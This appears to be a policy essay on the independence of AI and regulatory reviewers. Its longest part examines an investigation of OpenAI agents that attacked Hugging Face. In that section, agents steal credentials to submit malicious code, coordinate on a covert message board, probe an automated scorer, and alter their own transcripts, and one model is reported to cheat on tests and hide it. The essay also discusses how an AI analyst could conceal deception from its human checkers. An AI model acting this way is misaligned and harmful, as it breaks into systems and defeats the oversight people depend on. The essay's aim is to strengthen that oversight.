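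Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* on sociological grounds. In such scenarios, feedback always makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this is unlikely because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. Expectations can matter as much as facts. For example, customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of dependence on AI could likewise lead people to resist it well before they lose the ability to.

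Public resistance might change a reviewer's calculation in two ways. Citizens who insisted on keeping human staff and older systems would make refusal less disruptive. Citizens who hated a system could make approving it politically damaging, but a refusal made for that reason would also reveal little about whether the system was safe. Jedlička offers historical comparisons but does not estimate how strong such resistance would be, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how fast refusal will become more disruptive. An authority could learn more about its own position by switching the system off for a day and recording what stopped working.

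## Does a separate legal mandate produce independent decisions?

Supporters of structural rules expect officials to decide differently when the law protects them. No simple test can show whether they do, but political scientists have tried to check by comparing the legal independence of regulators and courts with their independence in practice.

### Studies of regulators and courts

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored regulatory agencies in 17 Western European countries and seven sectors on how much independence their statutes gave them. An agency scores higher if, for example, its head has a long fixed term, ministers cannot dismiss the head over policy, and the agency controls its own budget and staff. Gilardi wanted to explain why governments give up power to these agencies, but other researchers have since used the scores to study whether governments do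 so in practice.

The index measures only independence from politicians, so an agency funded entirely by fees from the industry it regulates scores higher on funding than one funded by government grants. Such fees could make a body that reviews AI companies dependent on those companies, so a high score would not show that it could criticise them without risking its funding.

Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence*, checked how well the items usually used to measure statutory independence fit together across 175 agencies worldwide. Some did not fit at all, including how an agency's head is appointed. Others, such as who controls the agency's personnel, hardly affect the final score. The weights reflect how closely each item tracks the others, so an item with a low weight, such as control of personnel, can still matter a great deal to the people working at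 an agency.

Actual independence is much harder to score. In a 2007 study of agencies in ten Western European countries, Maggetti measured it partly by the share of chief executives who left before two-thirds of their term was over. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) reports that Maggetti did not find formal independence to be an important influence on actual independence. An agency's age and its membership of European networks explained more, as did the number of *veto players*, the political actors who must agree before anyone can act against the agency.

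Maggetti also expected agencies to be less independent in countries where business and government work closely together, but found the opposite. This may be because an agency can rely on support from the industry it regulates to resist politicians. An AI institute that developers liked might survive a hostile minister in the same way, but it would then owe its survival to the companies it reviews.

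Hanretty and Koop traced the careers of 321 chief executives in a larger sample of 87 agencies. They measured how often an agency changed its chief executive within six months of a change of government, and how long chief executives stayed on average. They counted an agency as independent if its chief executives usually outlasted governments and served for many years.

Hanretty and Koop found that stronger legal protection went with modestly greater independence, after allowing for other differences between countries. Raising formal independence by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between agencies, raised actual independence by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The strength of the rule of law in the country mattered more than twice as much. In their example, making Greece's financial markets regulator as independent as Germany's would have required Greece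 to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator the third-strongest legal protection in the sample.

Even the modest effect is uncertain. Without the adjustments, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. The effect could still be real, because countries whose politicians tend to ignore the law may write stronger protections to compensate, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison. But when Hanretty and Koop counted changes of chief executive within nine or twelve months instead of six, the effect of formal independence narrowly missed statistical significance, even at a lenient threshold.

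Turnover also shows only whether regulators keep their jobs, not what they decide, so it can misjudge their independence. Portugal's government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, the head of its competition authority, who had argued with ministers over aggressive action against former state-owned utilities. His departure lowers the authority's score, although he seems to have lost the job partly for acting independently. A chief executive who pleased every government for fifteen years would have raised it. Hanretty and Koop found little sign of subservience among the 26 chief executives who had served for twelve years or more, so this problem may not have distorted their results much.

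Research on courts gives a similar picture. *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg, 2014) compared the protections in national constitutions with a measure of judges' actual independence that combines several existing indicators, some based on experts' ratings. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges made a clear difference, and they worked in combination. The measure is imperfect, since an expert may rate a country's judges as independent partly because its constitution looks good. The result is still plausible, because a government has little need to threaten a judge it picked for being agreeable, and careful selection does little to protect independence if the government can easily dismiss the judge.

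### A surveillance watchdog with one member left

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines how intelligence agencies' work affects people's privacy. Its members can read classified material. But the president, who is in charge of those agencies, nominates the board's members.

In 2023, the board reviewed Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. This surveillance also collects messages from Americans. The board was sharply divided, and its majority of three Democrats recommended requiring agencies to get a court's approval before looking at Americans' messages. Tucker reported for the Associated Press that Biden administration officials opposed this. The Democrats had therefore published an adverse finding against an administration of their own party.

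In 2025, President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The board has five seats and needs three members to conduct official business. In April 2026, its staff published a new study, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), under a policy for periods without a quorum. Williams is the only member named in it. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the staff largely praised the programme and warned that the FBI was searching Americans' data less often, perhaps out of hesitation, and might miss threats as a result.

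Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties, called it "a BethCLOB report", a play on the board's initials. A spokesperson replied that the staff's reports were professional and followed rules the board adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

The conclusions differed partly because the facts had changed. The FBI searched Americans' data more than 57,000 times in 2023 and 7,413 times in 2025. Congress had passed reforms in between. A full board might also have written a milder report, although some members would probably have dissented.

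There is also no sign that Williams gave in to pressure. She may have had a better opinion of the programme than her former colleagues did. The president did not need to frighten anyone, because removing the people who disagreed was enough. Everyone who remained could be sincere, so asking them whether they felt free to speak would not reveal the president's influence. This differs from the "prior compliance" that worried the EU judges, in which officials stay in their jobs and soften their decisions.

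Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that the president had removed them illegally. The judge wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). Two months later, the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal. It then put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

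### The Supreme Court's ruling on removal

The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. A statute allowed the president to dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court held 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed it.

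The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and can be removed at will. Making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing on behalf of the United States all count as executive power. The president can probably now remove the members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". The dissenting justices asked why only bodies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

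An American AI commission that could refuse to let a company use a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal. A body that only investigates and reports might have a better claim to protection, although the Supreme Court did not say exactly where executive power ends. The reviewers who can block a model could therefore be the easiest to remove.

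The privacy board's case may help settle this because the board advises and reports but does not regulate companies. In November 2026, a lawyer for the two dismissed members told the appeals court that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

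Congress can still limit a president's influence in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members) before an agency can act, or a larger majority for its decisions, so that one party cannot decide everything. These rules would suit an agency that people fear will do too much, but they are less suitable for a watchdog whose main power is to publish criticism, because a president could stop it from acting by removing enough members. Without a quorum, the privacy board could not conduct normal oversight, though its staff could still issue a favourable report.

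The ruling has also caused concern in Europe, where an EU decision that makes it easier for companies to send personal data to the United States relies partly on the FTC's independence. According to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026), the European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission in July to examine whether that decision could still stand. The FTC's commissioners may work exactly as before, but they no longer have the legal protection that the Commission had counted on.

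### Boards and trusts set up by companies

A private reviewer is not subject to the president's removal power, but it often gets its mandate from the company it reviews. How much that matters depends largely on whether anyone outside the company can insist that it keep the mandate in place.

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a separate trust and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts, but the board can only make recommendations on general policy. In January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosening its rules on hateful content, which it could do without asking the board. Three months later, the board publicly criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and departing from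 its normal procedure.

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors. This gives the Trust more power than Meta's Oversight Board has, because directors can replace the chief executive. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees would therefore have most reason to worry about their mandate when they planned to do something that nearly all the stockholders opposed.

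OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in 2024 as a committee of the company's board, with Sam Altman as a member. Altman left it a few months later, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a model's release until it was satisfied about safety. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments about the committee's role, including its power to halt a release. OpenAI would therefore find that power harder to abolish quietly than an ordinary internal policy. But the attorneys general cannot make the committee use that power, and its members still get most of their information from OpenAI's staff.

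### The White House Accord

In September 2026, the US government asked leading companies to set up more oversight of this kind. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company agreed to adopt:

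- Internal controls would monitor models for dangerous abilities, for instance in cybersecurity and biology, and stop them from getting into computer systems they should not enter.
- An internal team would check that the controls work and fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor would assess whether the controls and monitoring operate properly.
- An independent committee of the board of directors would oversee the team and the auditor, and receive their reports.

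The White House added dates after meeting the companies on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The administration argues, as stated in the Accord, that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds public trust. The signatories accept that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". A voluntary scheme can also start sooner than a compulsory one. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have auditors three months after signing, whereas Illinois's mandatory annual audits do not begin until 2028.

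Critics of voluntary schemes can point to the safety commitments that Joe Biden's administration obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023. Crowell & Moring note that the models have since become much more powerful, and that break-ins by AI agents have helped prompt a wave of state laws. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor and could presumably replace one it found too strict. Any company could also withdraw without breaking a law.

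Another weakness is that the auditor has to assess whether a company's controls operate properly, but the companies themselves are meeting regularly to set the standards. If those standards are undemanding, an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. The meetings might also shorten the Accord's life, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to stop attending.

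The Accord may well improve safety at companies that want to improve it. An internal team with clear duties can find faults that nobody was looking for, and directors who receive an auditor's written report will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But a company that regretted signing could greatly weaken its own oversight. So far, the main deterrents would be embarrassment and the government's displeasure, and the second would disappear if the administration lost interest.

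### Poland's AI authority

Poland's AI regulator has a legal mandate but no staff of its own. The country's AI act, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), creates a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the EU's AI Act. The lower house of parliament appoints the chair for five years with the upper house's consent. It can remove the chair early only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules. The chair and the two deputies may not belong to a political party. Four other regulators each choose one of the remaining members, so people from outside the commission's leadership hold four of the seven votes.

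Much of this would score well on Gilardi's index. But the digital affairs ministry provides the Commission's office and administrative support, and the Commission can authorise ministry employees to carry out much of its work, though not to issue its formal decisions. The act declares these employees independent while they do this work, although they remain on the ministry's staff.

According to interface's policy study *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), the digital affairs ministry first proposed a separate bureau with 100 staff, at a cost of about €105 million over ten years. The finance ministry objected that EU law did not require a new agency. By February 2026, the plan was for a unit of 70 people inside the digital affairs ministry, at a cost of about €65 million. A late change moved authority over the unit's personnel from the Commission's chair to the ministry's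 director general. Under the final act, the chair "cooperates" with the director general.

The EU judges objected to a similar arrangement in Austria, where Federal Chancellery officials staffed the body that supervised the Chancellery. Poland's ministry has an interest in the Commission's work too, because ministers must send their draft AI laws and policies to the Commission for comment. An employee who expects to spend a career at the ministry might hesitate to write a harsh opinion of a minister's bill. The judges might not object again, though, because the EU's AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", which may demand less than the "complete independence" of data protection law.

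A shortage of staff could affect the Commission's decisions more directly. A company will be able to ask for a binding opinion on how the AI Act applies to its product, and must propose an answer in its request. The Commission will have 30 days to reply, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's answer becomes the Commission's opinion. A ministry could therefore help companies get favourable rulings by leaving posts empty, without instructing anyone or overturning any decisions.

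The Commission has some protection against this. Its chair must assess every year whether it has the resources that EU law requires, and if it does not, the minister must act. The chair also publishes an annual report to parliament, so a shortage would be hard to hide. A staff of 70 would also be large by current standards. Spain's specialised AI agency employed about 30 people in mid-2025, according to an estimate by interface.

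It is too early to say how the Commission will behave. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems becomes applicable* (2026), most of the basic provisions took effect on 11 August 2026, but those on binding opinions, inspections and penalties were due to follow.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence would come from a change in reviewers' legal protection that was unrelated to their conduct. *Trump v. Slaughter* comes close, because commissioners at many American agencies probably lost their protection on the same day the Federal Reserve's governors had theirs confirmed. Researchers could collect decisions from before and after the ruling and ask readers who did not know the dates to judge how unwelcome each was to the president. If unwelcome decisions became rarer at the commissions but not at the Federal Reserve, that would suggest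 the protection had mattered.

Looking separately at commissioners who kept their seats would also help. If they became more compliant, they were probably responding to the threat of dismissal. If decisions changed only when new commissioners arrived, the cause was probably the president's choice of people, as it seems to have been at the privacy board. The comparison would be imperfect because Trump began dismissing commissioners in 2025, which gave others reason to be careful long before the ruling, and because setting interest rates is very different work from policing companies.

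AI reviewers are too few and too new for a study like that, but some useful facts could become public within a year or two. If an auditor working under the Accord reported that a company's controls had failed, outsiders could see whether the company hired that auditor again. In Poland, the Commission could publish how many of its binding opinions took effect only because it missed the deadline, and how many of the staff its chair requested have joined.

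## Can a reviewer check explanations that come from the system under review?

Officials with secure jobs and a full staff may still be unable to find out what an AI system has done, because the record is too long for people to read. METR and Redwood Research had this problem in August 2026, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. They described their methods in unusual detail, so outsiders can see which findings the investigators could check and which they largely had to accept from an AI model that was under investigation.

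### What OpenAI agreed to

In late July, METR published a list of what independent investigators would need after a serious AI incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. It then agreed to much narrower terms with OpenAI.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
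|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not the research model that ran nearly all the others |
| Complete transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | About 285 selected transcripts at first, and about 1,300 by the last visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |
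| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |

OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would behave in other circumstances.

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had to request data from OpenAI's systems because they could not fetch it themselves, and they could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices.

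The agreement listed seven questions. METR had proposed versions of six of them: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The investigators were not to ask whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

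OpenAI could not redact a general description of the scope and terms, but its right to redact other material reduced the evidence that readers could see. The investigators' private version quoted the agents' written reasoning more than a hundred times. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. Readers have to trust that the investigators understood the paraphrased passages, and the investigators marked a few of their paraphrases as uncertain.

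OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admitted that concern about future invitations had influenced their drafting, so outsiders would need to see the earlier drafts to know how much the report changed.

### How the investigators found out what was missing

The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more. It also supplied 1.2 million entries from a covert message board that the agents had used, but most of these arrived late on the final day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was. They asked for a broader set but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose to go ahead.

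During the second visit, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts they had for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

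With the fuller set of transcripts, the researchers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced each one, and identified the probable author of six more. An AI agent did the searching, but a person can easily confirm a match by comparing the message with the transcript. The check is useful because it tested the completeness of the transcripts against a separate record, the message board.

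The extra data changed the explanation of the attack. In *the hugging face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra describes initially believing that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. In fact, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer would grade those answers. Greenblatt wrote that the team reached a decent understanding of several central facts only on the last day of the last visit.

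The investigators discovered late that the agents had altered some of their own records, including entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations they found were small, obvious experiments, but their search missed at least one case they already knew about, and they could not rule out subtler changes. Even the original evidence therefore came partly from the systems under review.

### Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence

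Albergotti (2026) estimated in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the transcripts contained as much text as 10,000 typical novels. Three people each reading a novel a day would need about nine years to finish them.

The investigators instead used GPT-5.6 Sol to run twelve searches of all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model read the transcripts in sections, listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote up its conclusions, so AI agents had filtered the material twice before the investigators read these documents. The investigators also checked selected passages by hand, but for some searches they did not have time to read much of the analysis.

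METR gave three reasons for worrying about this method. The most straightforward was error. One agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on how the investigators worded a search. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their records, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%.

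The investigators also worried about bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst failed to explain that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action. Albergotti likens those agents to a bank robber's accomplices.

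METR thought its analysts might have been too charitable about the agents' motives, but might also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Readers therefore cannot correct for this bias just by assuming the agents behaved worse than the report suggests.

The remaining worry was deception, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack and METR already knew that it cheated. In METR's tests that June, it had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model and tried to hide the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) post about that evaluation, so that team does allow some unflattering findings to be published. However, Greenblatt wrote that the investigators had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage.

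There is good evidence of errors and bias in this investigation, but none of deliberate deception. However, deception would be the hardest of the three to detect, because a deceptive analyst could confine its false statements to passages that people were unlikely to read, whereas honest mistakes can turn up anywhere.

### Criticism of the investigation

Some of the harshest criticism came from people close to the investigators. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told reporters that the investigation covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. Agents had also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and some of this happened after 13 July, the last day the investigators could examine. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* also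 quotes Wijk, METR's chief scientist, calling the AI analysis "very credulous".

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that outsiders examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about their intellectual property. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they want a federal body, like the one that investigates plane crashes, that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

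The investigators had already responded to some of this. They wrote that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. OpenAI had also widened their access twice when they pointed out gaps, and had answered their questions during a busy period. OpenAI was still investigating the incident, and METR saw great value in involving outsiders that early.

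OpenAI published its own account on the same day, covering the whole incident in less depth. The investigators had not seen it beforehand or agreed to verify it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's account left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents. The investigators' report therefore added much that the public would probably not have learned otherwise, including how many agents took part and why.

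A body with the power to demand evidence would solve the problems that Arnold and Llerena describe. It could choose its own questions and dates, and OpenAI could not dismiss it. But it would collect far more transcripts, so it would need even more help to read them. The criticism of OpenAI's terms is convincing, but better terms would leave the problem of interpretation mostly unsolved.

### Whether another company's model would help

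One remedy is to have a different company's model read the transcripts, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would have allowed this in its offices. A rival's model might have been less biased toward OpenAI's agents, but research on AI judges suggests it could still have made many of the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge answers from 39 models to thousands of difficult questions. The judges had to decide whether each answer was right without seeing the correct one. The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions, to measure how similar their mistakes were. To avoid counting two models as similar just because both were usually right, they calculated

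similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A score of 0 means two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate.

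Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a larger set with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of highly accurate models from different companies. This is a problem for oversight because a reviewer would naturally choose the most accurate model available.

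A larger panel of judges does not help much either. Suppose *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors. Their votes are then worth about as much as those of

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli counted an answer as correct if it was the most popular choice among 100 people.

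Later results are slightly better but support the same conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families on one set of questions, but fewer on another, so using different families does not reliably reduce shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge and found that the two also tended to make the same errors.

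Suppose two AI readers each miss 10% of the important passages in a set of transcripts. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same passage 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's test, both will miss it about 4.5% of the time. The second reader still cuts the misses by more than half, but a reviewer who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining misses by a factor of four or five.

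These experiments used short questions with known answers, and most of the models tested are now old. Nobody has shown that the figures apply to the much harder job of reading transcripts of misbehaving agents. The experiments also measured unintentional mistakes, so they reveal little about whether one model would knowingly protect another.

### A court that relied on the government's description

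Long before reviewers used AI, they had trouble with explanations that came from the organisations they were reviewing. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorises surveillance, usually after hearing only from the government. From 2006, it let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but allowed analysts to search them only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism.

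In January 2009, the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule from the beginning. Every day, the agency automatically compared new records with a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had met the standard. In a March order, Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the court had based its approvals on a "flawed depiction" of how the NSA used the data. The NSA said that nobody at the agency had fully understood the system's technical design, which, if true, means the judges had relied on experts who did not fully understand the system themselves.

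The Surveillance Court could respond because it still had the power to refuse. For about six months, Walton required the agency to get approval for individual searches, except when someone's life was in immediate danger.

In 2011, the government admitted that another programme, which targeted foreigners, was also picking up messages between people inside the United States. Judge John Bates wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had revealed a substantial misrepresentation about a major surveillance programme. This time he had more than a corrected description to rely on, because NSA staff examined a representative sample of about 50,000 of the items the agency had collected. Bates used the results to estimate that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and ruled that its way of handling some of them was unlawful.

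The sample was an improvement because it gave the judge numbers to question, and those numbers contributed to an adverse finding. But the reviewed agency still chose and read the messages. The Surveillance Court had not discovered either problem itself, and in both years it depended on the government to correct its own account. Congress later allowed the judges to appoint outside advisers, including technical experts.

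### What the aviation regulator did not know about the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed aircraft manufacturers' employees to do much of the work of certifying that new aircraft meet safety rules, because the agency has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturer knows the design best. Commercial flying became very safe under this system, so oversight that depends on a manufacturer's expertise does not always fail.

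Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing originally described MCAS as a limited feature for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but during development it extended the software to lower speeds and gave it much more control over the tail. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes.

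The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing a change to MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

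Part of the problem was deception. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training officials about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. But honest employees could have caused a similar result by failing to update a document. The engineers were reviewing an earlier version of the software and had no routine way to find out.

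METR's investigators were in a similar position when they had only 285 transcripts. They found out how much was missing by comparing the transcripts with a separate record. The FAA could have compared Boeing's safety documents with the software on its test aircraft, but the people who knew what the aircraft was doing and the people reading the documents did not combine what they knew.

### Separate people and separate tools

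Engineers have a standard for reviewers who check complex systems. IEEE 1012, published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers the work of checking that a system meets its requirements and does what its users need. It describes three kinds of independence for the people who do this:

- *Technical independence* means that the reviewers did not help to develop the system and form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution.
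- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developer's approval.
- *Financial independence* means that the developer does not control the reviewers' budget.

METR's investigators were technically independent in one respect, since they had not built the agents and worked hard to form their own view. They had much less managerial independence, because OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and could redact the report.

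Under the standard, reviewers should also use or develop their own tools, separate from the developer's. Where this would cost too much, they can share some tools, but they should first test them for flaws that could hide errors in the system under review. GPT-5.6 Sol was such a shared tool. A tendency to excuse agents' behaviour could affect both an agent during an attack and the analyst that reads about the attack later.

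METR tested the model's work on some tasks. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so AI agents built a method for estimating them. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times from the method, one at a time, and compared them with its estimates. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time. The investigators also obtained 20 correct times from OpenAI, and these broadly confirmed the result. However, they warned that some estimates could be hours off where known times were scarce.

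The reviewers had no comparable test of whether GPT-5.6 Sol could recognise deception. Such a test would have required a set of passages that people had already labelled, and there was little time to make one. METR's chronology is therefore better supported than its account of the agents' motives, even though the same model did much of the work on both.

### How to check a borrowed explanation

People can check an AI system's summary most easily when every claim cites a particular passage. They can then read some of the passages and count how often the claims are right. Greenblatt describes asking the AI analysts to set out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to judge. Checking cited passages catches false claims but not omissions, because a summary has no references to what it leaves out.

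To find omissions, reviewers have to read material that the AI system did not mark as important. If they read 300 such passages, chosen at random, and find nothing serious, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unmarked passages contain anything serious. If there are a million passages, that still allows for nearly 10,000 serious ones. Random reading can therefore show that a behaviour was uncommon, but not that it never happened. METR wrote that its searches could not rule out worse examples of deception, particularly if they occurred only a few times.

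Records that the reviewed party does not control can help with rare events. Hugging Face kept its own records of the attack and published an analysis. METR used Hugging Face's account of when it cut off the agents' access, and the agents' transcripts supported the same date. OpenAI's agents may have been able to alter their own transcripts, but agreement between those transcripts and Hugging Face's records is much harder to fake. But many AI incidents have no outside victim, and in those cases every record may belong to the developer.

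A second team could also repeat the work with the original records but without the first team's summaries. If it reached the same answers using different tools, readers would have good reason to believe them. At present nobody can do this for the OpenAI investigation without OpenAI's permission, because the company holds the transcripts. An independent custodian could keep a copy under strict security, which would also stop a developer from deleting the evidence later.

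A reviewer could publish the results of these checks with its conclusions, including how often the AI reader missed passages that people had found, how much of the evidence people had read, and how closely a second reader's errors matched the first's. The reviewer could also plant a fault to create a case where it already knows the answer. If the error rates were low and the main conclusions still held after removing every claim that rested only on an AI summary, outsiders could reasonably accept the explanation even though it came from the system under review.

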